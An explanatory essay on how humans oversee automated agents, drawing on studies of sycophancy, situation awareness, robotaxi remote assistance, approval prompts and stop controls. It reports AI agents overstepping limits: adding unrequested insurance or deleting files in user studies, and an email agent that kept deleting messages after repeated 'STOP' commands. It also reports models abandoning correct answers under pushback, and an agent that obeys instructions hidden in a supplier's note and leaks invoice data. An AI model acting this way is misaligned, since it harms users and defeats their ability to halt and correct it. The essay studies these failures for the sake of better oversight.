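An agent can fail by ignoring good advice or by following bad advice, and a single compliance rate does not separate the two failures. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, make this point about "flip rates", which measure how often a model changes its answer when a user pushes back. They replayed conversations about 760,000 times across eleven leading models, comparing each reply with one from the same conversation without the user's objection. Where there was a correct answer, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without showing any work, but a flip rate counts both as the same behaviour.

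The wording of the objection also mattered. Some objections stated the opposite answer, while others only challenged the model's answer, and the models most affected by one kind were not generally those most affected by the other. The effect was several times larger when a model was close to undecided. Because an adviser's influence on an agent varies in these ways, a company could not capture it in a single published measurement.

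Making an agent less likely to follow wrong advice can also make it less likely to follow correct advice. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training a model not to yield to a user who offers no new information can also make it worse at correcting a mistake when the user supplies evidence. A robotaxi company could face the same problem after an incident like the one in Austin. If it made its cars less likely to act on the answer "No", they would pass fewer school buses but also spend more time stopped behind ordinary ones.

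Suppose an adviser sends 100 messages, 90 right and 10 wrong. One agent acts on 72 of the right messages and 3 of the wrong ones. Another acts on 65 of the right messages and all 10 wrong ones. Both act on 75 messages, but if ignoring a right message costs $10 and following a wrong one costs $100, the first agent's mistakes cost $480 and the second's cost $1,250. An agent that followed every message would lose $1,000, which is more than the $900 it would lose by ignoring them all.

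Developers of software agents can already measure how often an agent ignores correct advice or follows wrong advice by rerunning tasks with correct messages, wrong messages and no messages. Robotaxi companies could do something similar in simulation. Waymo tests whether its cars refuse unsafe paths. A similar test for factual answers would replay recorded requests, substitute a wrong answer for the correct one, and count how often the car went ahead.

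## Can an adviser outside the task know enough?

Even when an agent follows advice, the advice helps only if the adviser understands what is going on. Psychologists call this situation awareness. A widely used model by the engineer Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. Someone looking at a stopped bus through a car's cameras might notice flashing red lights, realise that pupils are getting on, and predict that one may run across the road. Someone who notices the lights but takes them for hazard lights has reached only the first level.

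Researchers can measure situation awareness by pausing a simulation and asking people what state the system is in. They can also count mistakes that suggest a person has lost track, such as following a machine's wrong advice without noticing the error.

### Losing track of an automated task

People are "out of the loop" when they have lost track of a task because a machine is doing it. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied this by having students make navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning. The experiment varied how much control the students kept, and then the expert system failed, leaving them to manage alone. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the amount of control the students had kept strongly affected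 how much awareness they lost.

The loss may occur because people's attention drifts, they trust the machine too much, or they get less feedback than they would from doing the task. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely reason in their experiment was that people shifted from actively working out the answer to passively taking in what the system showed them. If so, telling overseers to watch more carefully will not fully solve the problem.

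In a later experiment, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber found that people recovered less well from automation failures if they had not been carrying out the task themselves. That is discouraging for advice-only oversight, because an adviser never carries out the task. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes the general problem as a conundrum, much as Bainbridge had: the more reliable a system becomes, the less its operators know about what it is doing and the less able they are to take over.

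### What 18 experiments found

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system is more automated if it does more of the work at one stage of a task, or if it also takes on later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. For each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and by results, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means the measured result always rose with more automation, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means there was no consistent relationship.

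| What the experiments measured | Experiments with data | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation helped while it worked and did harm when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. With more automation, situation awareness fell in five experiments, showed no difference in four and rose in two.

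The effect was much stronger in six experiments that compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also selects actions. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions helps people stay aware of the situation, so they cope better when the automation fails. But the researchers made this comparison after seeing the main results, and the −0.90 comes from at most four experiments because the others had no data on failures.

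Robotaxis and software agents select their own actions, so they fall on the side of this boundary where the experiments found the most harm.

### Does the effect appear in real work?

Jamieson and Skraaning objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that most of the 18 experiments had students doing laboratory tasks. Only four used other participants, and those four show little sign of the effect. The degree of automation made no significant difference to any measure among air traffic controllers. More automation improved routine performance among airline pilots but worsened it in one experiment with military personnel.

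Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then reported a more realistic test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews carried out procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

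Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the computerised system never failed in the experiment. Instead, a valve failed to close, and the system was there to help the crew with equipment that included it. It would not be surprising if better help made a fault in the plant easier to handle. A test of the lumberjack effect would have to make the help itself fail, for example by having it suggest a wrong step.

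The reply also questioned the measurements. To test situation awareness, the experimenters asked crews which readings mattered, but an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, and it may have had too few crews to detect a difference after the failure. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt further out of the loop with more automation. Wickens and colleagues concluded that whether the effect occurs in complex real work "remains an open issue".

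The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the meta-analysis first suggested. People who have recently learned a task tend to recover less well when a machine that was choosing their actions fails. It is unclear how far this applies to experienced professionals, because the most realistic experiment didn't test it. That experiment does suggest that automation need not reduce professionals' awareness while it works properly.

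### Joining a scene partway through

Most of these experiments are about people who have to take over a task by hand. Remote assistants never take over by hand, and Waymo's don't monitor the cars either. They therefore avoid the long periods of monitoring that Bainbridge described, and because they weren't already following the scene, they can't lose track of it.

The disadvantage is that the assistant starts with no picture of the scene. Perceiving what is in an image can be quick, but predicting what will happen next often depends on what happened before. A driver may have seen a child walk behind a parked van, while an assistant who joins afterwards will see only the van. The assistant's display could replay the previous 20 seconds, but at normal speed that would take 20 seconds, and Waymo says the whole exchange usually takes only seconds.

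Training can help people read unfamiliar scenes quickly. McNamara wrote that Waymo tests applicants' spatial recognition and trains them on recordings of real events. In their letters to Markey, the companies do not report how often trained assistants misread a scene.

The dispute over the nuclear experiment also helps to distinguish two kinds of request. Sometimes a car correctly detects that it can't interpret something, such as a police officer's gesture, and requests help with it. This is like the stuck valve, because the problem is in the world and the system that presents it to the human assistant is working. At other times the car interprets the scene wrongly and requests help with the wrong thing. The system that the assistant relies on has then failed, a case that Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment did not test.

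A user who returns to a coding agent after an hour also joins partway through. The user knows what the work is for but not what the agent has changed, and the quickest way to find out is to read the agent's summary. If the agent has misunderstood the task, its summary will probably contain the same misunderstanding.

### What a yes-or-no question leaves out

The agent usually decides what to ask, so its question directs the adviser's attention. Suppose a car stops at a dark traffic light where a police officer is directing traffic by hand. The car asks, "Is this signal out?" and the adviser correctly answers "Yes". The car then wrongly treats the junction as a four-way stop because it didn't ask about the officer.

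Software agents can cause the same problem. A coding agent might ask, "Does the website still use this file?" The user truthfully says no, and the agent deletes the file. That night, the company's backup program fails because it needed the file. A more open question, such as "What would break if I deleted this?", might have reminded the user of the backups.

A yes-or-no question can also combine several facts. The assistant for the car in Austin had to say whether a vehicle was a school bus with active signals, so "No" could have meant that it wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. Answers to two separate questions would have shown which fact the assistant got wrong.

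More accurate assistants cannot fix a badly chosen question. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions leave out the fact that matters most, and assistants answer 98% of the 1,000 correctly, giving 20 wrong answers. Perfect assistants would eliminate those 20 errors, but the 50 flawed questions would remain. A company that checked only whether each answer matched its question would score its assistants at 98% and miss the flawed questions.

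Showing the adviser what the agent plans to do, as Zoox and Motional do, can reduce the problem. In the dark traffic light example, an assistant who saw that the car was about to enter the junction would have more reason to notice the police officer. But seeing the plan can also sway the adviser's judgement.

Another option is to ask the adviser to describe anything important in the scene. The agent then has to interpret a description instead of a yes or no, and the adviser needs more time. If an open question takes 60 seconds to answer and a yes-or-no question takes 30, the same staff can answer only half as many open questions.

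### When many cars ask at once

The time an adviser has for each question depends on how many others are waiting. Suppose 70 assistants support 3,000 vehicles, which is about the size of Waymo's service in February 2026. Suppose also that each vehicle makes two requests an hour that an assistant has to answer, and that each request takes 30 seconds. These last two numbers are invented, because the companies do not publish their request rates or exact handling times. The vehicles would then make 6,000 requests an hour, which take 50 hours of work, so the 70 assistants would be busy about 71% of the time.

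If the request rate doubles, the assistants get 100 hours of work every hour but can do only 70. They answer 8,400 of the 12,000 hourly requests, so the queue grows by 3,600 an hour. The table shows what happens when the rate rises, the questions take longer, or both.

| Requests per vehicle per hour | Time per request | Work arriving each hour | Requests waiting after one hour | Wait for a request that joins the queue then |
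|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 seconds | 50 hours | Almost none | Almost none |
| 4 | 30 seconds | 100 hours | 3,600 | 26 minutes |
| 2 | 60 seconds | 100 hours | 1,800 | 26 minutes |
| 4 | 60 seconds | 200 hours | 7,800 | 1 hour 51 minutes |

The queue also outlasts the surge. If the rate doubled for an hour and then fell back to two 30-second requests an hour, 3,600 requests would be waiting. The assistants would have spare capacity for 2,400 requests an hour, so they would need another hour and a half to clear the queue.

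A shared pool of assistants works very well when cars need help at unrelated times. For the first row of the table, a standard queueing formula suggests that only about 1 request in 200 would have to wait. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, but a power cut, a flood or a software fault can make hundreds of cars request help at once, and can also make each request harder to answer.

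Companies can respond by adding assistants or reducing the number of requests. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and will transfer work between centres, bring in more staff or make fewer robotaxis available. Transferring work helps only if the other centre has staff to spare.

Cars can also leave the queue by resolving a situation without help, and better software can reduce how often they request it. But rapid expansion could bring new kinds of request. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that Waymo was deploying its cars in 15 US cities and that they kept encountering situations they had no script for.

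People who run several software agents can reach the same limit. If one person supervises ten agents, and each asks four questions an hour that take 90 seconds to answer properly, answering them takes the whole hour. One more question means either a delay or a hurried answer.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. According to the company's first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that they should go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but their requests for confirmation created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

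Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a later filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic lights were out by noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers began to take longer. Some cars stayed at junctions while they waited. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

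According to the filing, cars in this situation wait until an assistant deals with their request. This is an exception to Waymo's general claim that a car keeps deciding for itself and usually resolves its own question. Waiting is cautious at a single junction, but when hundreds of cars have the same question, it removes the main way of shortening the queue.

The staffing example suggests that this could easily happen. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Suppose that all 829 were there at once and the rest of a 3,000-car fleet kept making two requests an hour. The 70 assistants would then reach their limit when each car in the affected area made about five requests an hour, or one every 12 minutes. A car crossing a city where the traffic lights are out could easily reach another dark light more often than that.

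Waymo counted 1,593 stops in the area that lasted at least two minutes. The count includes cars held up by traffic and other ordinary causes, so not all of them show a shortage of assistants. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had at first refused to give the number, citing trade secrets.

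The delays affected other people too. San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) reported that people had to retrieve Waymo cars in at least 63 cases. Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests had also slowed the hotline. At the same hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, although its letter to Markey two weeks earlier had included the number of each.

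More assistants would have shortened the queue but might not have cleared every jam. In a commentary on the power cut, Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have had to move certain cars first. That is difficult if remote assistants handle each car separately. An assistant could answer one car's question correctly without knowing that a second car was stuck behind it or that a third was blocking its way out.

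Waymo's main changes were meant to reduce the number of questions. It added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and it can now mark a whole region as having a power cut. Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the hearing that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights.

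This uses human knowledge more efficiently, because one person can supply a fact that hundreds of cars would otherwise each have to request. But fewer people then look at each junction. If a police officer is directing traffic there, the car has to detect this by itself or recognise that it still needs to request advice.

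## Do people who approve actions catch the bad ones?

An approval prompt protects a user only if the user refuses bad actions and accepts good ones. In 2001, Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter published a test of this with 30 airline pilots, who flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. The cockpit automation used management by consent, which means it waited for the pilot's approval before acting. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction set incompatible goals, and in others the automation was about to carry it out wrongly.

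The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and let the automation go ahead. They did worst when the automation was carrying out an instruction wrongly, especially when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blamed poor feedback from the automation and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains why extra actions are hard to spot. Pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check particular readings to confirm what they expect, instead of scanning all the instruments. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, for example, some flight computers delete all the altitude limits programmed for the descent. Pilots don't expect this, so they often don't look for it. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the information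 they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

People who approve a software agent's actions can overlook things they didn't ask for. Someone who asks an agent to book a taxi, for example, will probably check the time and the address but may not notice that the agent has also added insurance.

### Approving what nobody asked for

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how people respond to overreach, or actions that go beyond what the user asked for. The study had 113 participants in the United States, none of whom worked in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, which included handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven were overreach.

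One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model let eight of the actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. A third group wrote rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

People who decided on every action approved 94% of the necessary actions, but they also approved 40% of the overreach. The table shows how often each group approved the overreach it was asked about.

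| Overreach | Decided on every action | Asked after automatic review | Asked under their own rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
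| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Some of these approvals may not be mistakes, since a traveller might be glad the agent called the airport. Excluding that call, people who decided on every action approved 32% of the remaining overreach. About a third of them approved permanently deleting a work file that nobody had asked the agent to delete, which is harder to defend.

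The people who wrote rules could have blocked overreach in advance, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. In this group, 60% of the overreach went ahead, mostly because a participant approved it when the agent asked. That figure includes everyone, while the 67% in the table leaves out people who had chosen "never" and so received no prompt. The gap is therefore not just a result of who was asked.

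Yan could not establish why the rule writers approved more. They may have relaxed because they had already set some rules, but the experiment did not test this. Participants also approved actions they had earlier said the agent should never take. This happened in 24 of the 56 cases where a participant had then written a rule that made the agent ask about such an action. All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

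The participants had no money or personal data at stake, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. But the session took about 11 minutes, too short for anyone to get very tired of prompts.

### Programmers who checked and still missed the fault

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers a coding agent and six short tasks each. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, faulty code that failed an automatic check in two, and faulty code that passed the check in the other two. Programmers could find the faults in those last two only by reading the code, thinking through the requirements or running further tests. The instructions warned them that the check covered only basic functions.

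The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they had missed a fault as when they had fixed one.

They went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but their extra checks often could not have revealed the fault. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily have exposed this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have, because the code would have returned the full charge instead of zero.

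In 23 tasks, the programmers ran only general checks, such as rerunning an example or telling the agent to check its own code. In 40, they tested something specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the fault. They did not recognise that evidence in five cases, and in four more they recognised the fault but failed to fix it.

Counting how often people click, test or ask questions is therefore a poor way to tell whether they are overseeing an agent. Time was more informative, as programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Skill also mattered, with the seven advanced programmers fixing 57% of the silent faults and the six beginners fixing 17%. People with more experience of using agents did no better than others.

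The overall success rate of 39% depends heavily on which faults the researchers planted. The programmers fixed 75% of the faults in the billing task but only 8% in the hardest task.

### A better display that made people too confident

An agent that browses the web produces a long record of its steps, which the user can read before accepting its answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people use such records. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company and an agent called Magentic-UI.

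In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer. Participants complained that the record was too long and repetitive, which made it hard to catch up after doing something else.

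The second study tried three shorter summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written explanation with links to screenshots, and a specification, which listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the written explanation and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

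In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the ordinary record with a display that combined the specification with the full record and linked each requirement to the evidence for it.

| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time when people correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

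The new display made people faster at finding errors but had no meaningful effect on accuracy, though a study this small could easily miss a moderate improvement. It also made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, so a company that asked its users how confident they felt would have concluded that the new display was clearly better. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the false confidence came partly from the display's green ticks, which marked the requirements that the agent had assessed as met, even when it was wrong.

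### Approval fatigue in everyday use

People who have to approve many actions can stop paying close attention, which software developers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this happening to users of its coding agent, which by default asked before running commands or changing files. Some of this inattention may be sensible, because checking can take more effort than it saves.

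Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic also tested how often people stopped dangerous commands disguised as harmless ones. The website Hyrax reports that testers blocked 143 of 1,053 (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier, a model that reviews each action in the user's place, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as the session went on.

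The decline is strong evidence of fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the failure. Even at the start of a session, testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands. The commands were disguised, which made them harder to recognise than obviously destructive ones. Anthropic published the results to justify making the classifier the default for most of its plans, which gave it a reason to emphasise how badly people did.

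In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of accidents in which agents misused their access to files, for example by deleting personal documents or leaking passwords. Weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a program's set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

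These reports show that users need fewer, more informative approval prompts. They cannot show how often approval fails, because people rarely post about a prompt that worked.

### What a 97% acceptance rate can show

A user who approves 97% of prompts might not be reading them, or might be reading them carefully and finding few problems. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

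Telling these users apart takes two measurements. The hit rate, H, is the share of bad actions that the person refuses. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of good actions that the person refuses. If p is the share of proposed actions that are bad, then:

share of all actions refused = pH + (1 − p)F

Suppose two users each receive 10,000 approval prompts, 300 of them for bad actions, and each refuses 300 prompts. The first refuses 240 bad actions and 60 good ones. The second refuses at random, stopping about 9 bad actions and 291 good ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 97%, but the first user's hit rate is 80% and the second's is about 3%.

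An acceptance rate can still limit an approver's possible hit rate, the share of bad actions they refuse. If an approver refuses 3% of all actions, the bad actions they catch make up at most 3% of the total, so their hit rate is at most 3% divided by the share of actions that are bad. If 10% of actions are bad, the approver catches at most 30% of them. If only 1% are bad, the hit rate could be anything from zero to 100%.

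A reviewer can approve nearly every action and still catch most of the bad ones, so an acceptance rate alone is a poor measure of review. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an automatic reviewer that examines actions that would take the agent outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work freely. OpenAI found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of these actions in the company's own use. In a separate test, it refused 90.3% of actions designed to be overeager, such as unintended transfers of data (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent*). The people in Yan's experiment who decided on every action accepted only about 73% of them, but stopped just 60% of the overreach. The two tests used different actions, so they do not show that the reviewer is better than those people.

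Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate gives a simple measure of how well an approver tells good actions from bad. Someone who approves everything, refuses everything or refuses at random scores zero. In Yan's experiment, the people who decided on every action scored about 54 points, refusing 60% of the overreaching actions and 6% of the necessary ones. Reporting the two rates separately is still useful, because a missed deletion may do far more harm than an unnecessary refusal.

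A hit rate is hard to measure in ordinary work because bad actions are rare. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is bad and a user answers 100 prompts a day. Estimating the user's hit rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 96 bad actions, and the user would need 960 working days to encounter that many. OpenAI used artificial cases in its safety tests because its traffic contained too few dangerous actions.

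An employer could instead plant five bad actions a day among the real ones, with a safeguard to stop them from running, and estimate the share the user catches in about 20 days. But the user would see bad actions about 50 times as often as before and might become more alert, so the estimate would probably be too high.

### Fewer prompts

Sending fewer prompts, the obvious remedy for prompt fatigue, saved time in Yan's experiment but did not make people better at recognising overreach. Automatic review cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 and raised the share that were overreach from 39% to 70%. People still approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% when they decided on everything.

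Fewer prompts might have helped in a longer session, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment got much worse after 50 prompts. But if fewer prompts did no more than prevent that decline, users would still block only about 17% of disguised dangerous commands.

Automatic reviewers can take over most approval decisions. Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with its automatic reviewer than when users approve actions themselves. Anthropic reported that auto mode, which uses its classifier, matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. In its data from real use, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval involved serious unintended harm, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. People may choose different modes for different work, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI warns that its reviewer does not guarantee security.

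These results are a good reason to use automatic review, but they don't show that it makes people better at approving actions. Automatic review mostly removes people from the decision, so they have less control over individual actions.

Rules can also reduce the number of prompts, but only if people are willing to decide in advance what to allow or block. In Yan's experiment, a "never" rule for private information would have blocked all overreach involving such information without blocking any necessary action, but only 10 of the 35 rule writers chose it. Yan suggests that agents could learn narrower rules from users' repeated decisions, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient, and ask users to confirm them.

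### Consequences instead of commands

An action can look harmless in an approval prompt because the harmful part happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the detailed invoice data into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

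Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt and gave each volunteer six good requests and six bad ones. The simplest prompt briefly described the action, the second gave its exact details, and the third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected the relevant earlier steps to the pending action and stated their combined effect. In the invoice example, it stated that the agent had built the attachment from the raw invoice data and would now send it to the auditor.

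| What the prompt showed | Bad actions refused | Good actions refused | Difference | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 36.7 points | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 46.7 points | 23 seconds |
| Details, instructions and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 55.0 points | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 61.7 points | 33 seconds |

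With the fuller prompts, refusals of bad actions rose by 31 points and refusals of good ones by 6, so people got better at telling them apart rather than just becoming more suspicious. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. The benefit of rearranging it is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last version reduced approvals of bad actions by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. That version made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps.

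Half the requests in the experiment were bad, far more than most users would encounter. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests were bad and people refused good and bad requests at the same rates as in the experiment. Compared with the brief description, the consequence prompt would stop about 31 more bad actions and block about 578 more good ones. That is roughly 19 unnecessary refusals for each extra bad action stopped, and each decision would take twice as long. That tradeoff could be worthwhile for payments or confidential files, but probably not for every small edit. The real rates would also change, because people who rarely see a bad request are likely to become less careful.

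This kind of prompt depends on the system correctly identifying the action's consequence. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to do this, and it detected 89% of the violations in a separate test. If the monitor misses a violation, the prompt may reassure the user about an action they should refuse.

### Reviewing plans and finished changes

A user can review an agent's plan before the agent starts, instead of approving each step. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, according to Hyrax, so they are clearly willing to refuse some proposals. A plan also concerns what the user wants, which the user usually knows better than what a command will do.

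Rejection and acceptance rates alone don't measure how well users catch bad plans or actions. Users who reject many plans might be turning down sound ones over small preferences while still approving dangerous ones. A good plan can also lead to a bad result. In the aquarium task, the agent sensibly set out to compare the cost of annual passes with that of daily tickets, but went wrong when it guessed a price. Reviewing plans is therefore a better defence against an agent pursuing the wrong goal than against mistakes it makes while carrying out the plan.

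Users can also review an agent's work after it has finished, if they can still undo it. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. The user sees which files the agent has changed, deleted or renamed, instead of predicting the changes from a command. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS and interrupted the user less. YoloFS still asks the user before an agent reads a sensitive file, because nobody can undo the leak of a password.

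In 11 further tasks, commands had harmful side effects that the agent did not know about in advance. YoloFS showed the agent what each command had changed, and the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, so the agent left them for the user to review. A user might also find those changes the hardest to recognise as harmful. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment also reviewed finished work, and they failed to fix most of the silent faults.

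### Making failures visible

The same programmers readily identified faults that made the automatic check fail. A comment explained what had gone wrong, and they could not hand in the code until it passed. The check therefore did much of the approver's job of finding faults, but only for faults that someone had thought to test for.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. The programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

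Telling people about their own mistakes seems more promising. Halfway through the experiment, the programmers saw the results of their first three tasks. They fixed 28% of the silent faults before seeing those results and 51% afterwards. They did extra checks just as often in both halves, but in the second half more of the checks produced evidence of the fault, and the programmers were better at recognising it. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

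An employer who plants bad actions to measure its approvers could also use them to give this kind of feedback. An approver who let one through would learn immediately what they had missed, instead of weeks later or never. But if the extra care this prompts wears off as quickly as it seemed to in the experiment, the employer would have to keep planting bad actions.

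## Does control require the power to stop the agent?

An approver who recognises a bad action still needs a way to prevent it. People use "stop" for several different powers over an agent, some much weaker than others.

The weakest form of intervention is a request, which the agent takes into account like any other message. A user who types "leave the database alone" to a coding agent is making a request. So is a Motional staff member who directs a car to stop near an emergency scene, because, according to Wempe, the car's own system controls how, or whether, to carry out a manoeuvre.

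A gate is software outside the agent that holds an action until a person approves it. A switch stops the agent regardless of what the agent has decided, for example by closing the program that runs it or cutting its power.

A request is advice. Refusing consent at a gate also fits within advice-only oversight because the person is only answering a proposal, even though the refusal binds the agent. A switch goes beyond advice because its user acts on the agent directly instead of telling it something, though without taking over the task. A gate controls only the actions that pass through it, while a switch can also end actions the agent never proposed.

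### An email agent that kept deleting

In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps, began deleting emails from Summer Yue's inbox. Krebs on Security (2026) identified Yue as director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab. She described the incident in posts on X, which Willison (2026) reproduced.

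Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary to make room for more. Yue wrote that the agent lost her instruction during compaction.

At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept running commands to clear out old messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a screenshot in which she later told the agent that it had not stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host".

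Yue's instruction to wait for her approval was a request rather than a gate, and it was stored in a conversation that the agent could lose. Yan cites the incident to make this point and describes a real gate, which is a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each action against the user's rules before forwarding it. If the program cannot classify an action with confidence, it asks the user. Compaction would not have removed a rule stored in such a program.

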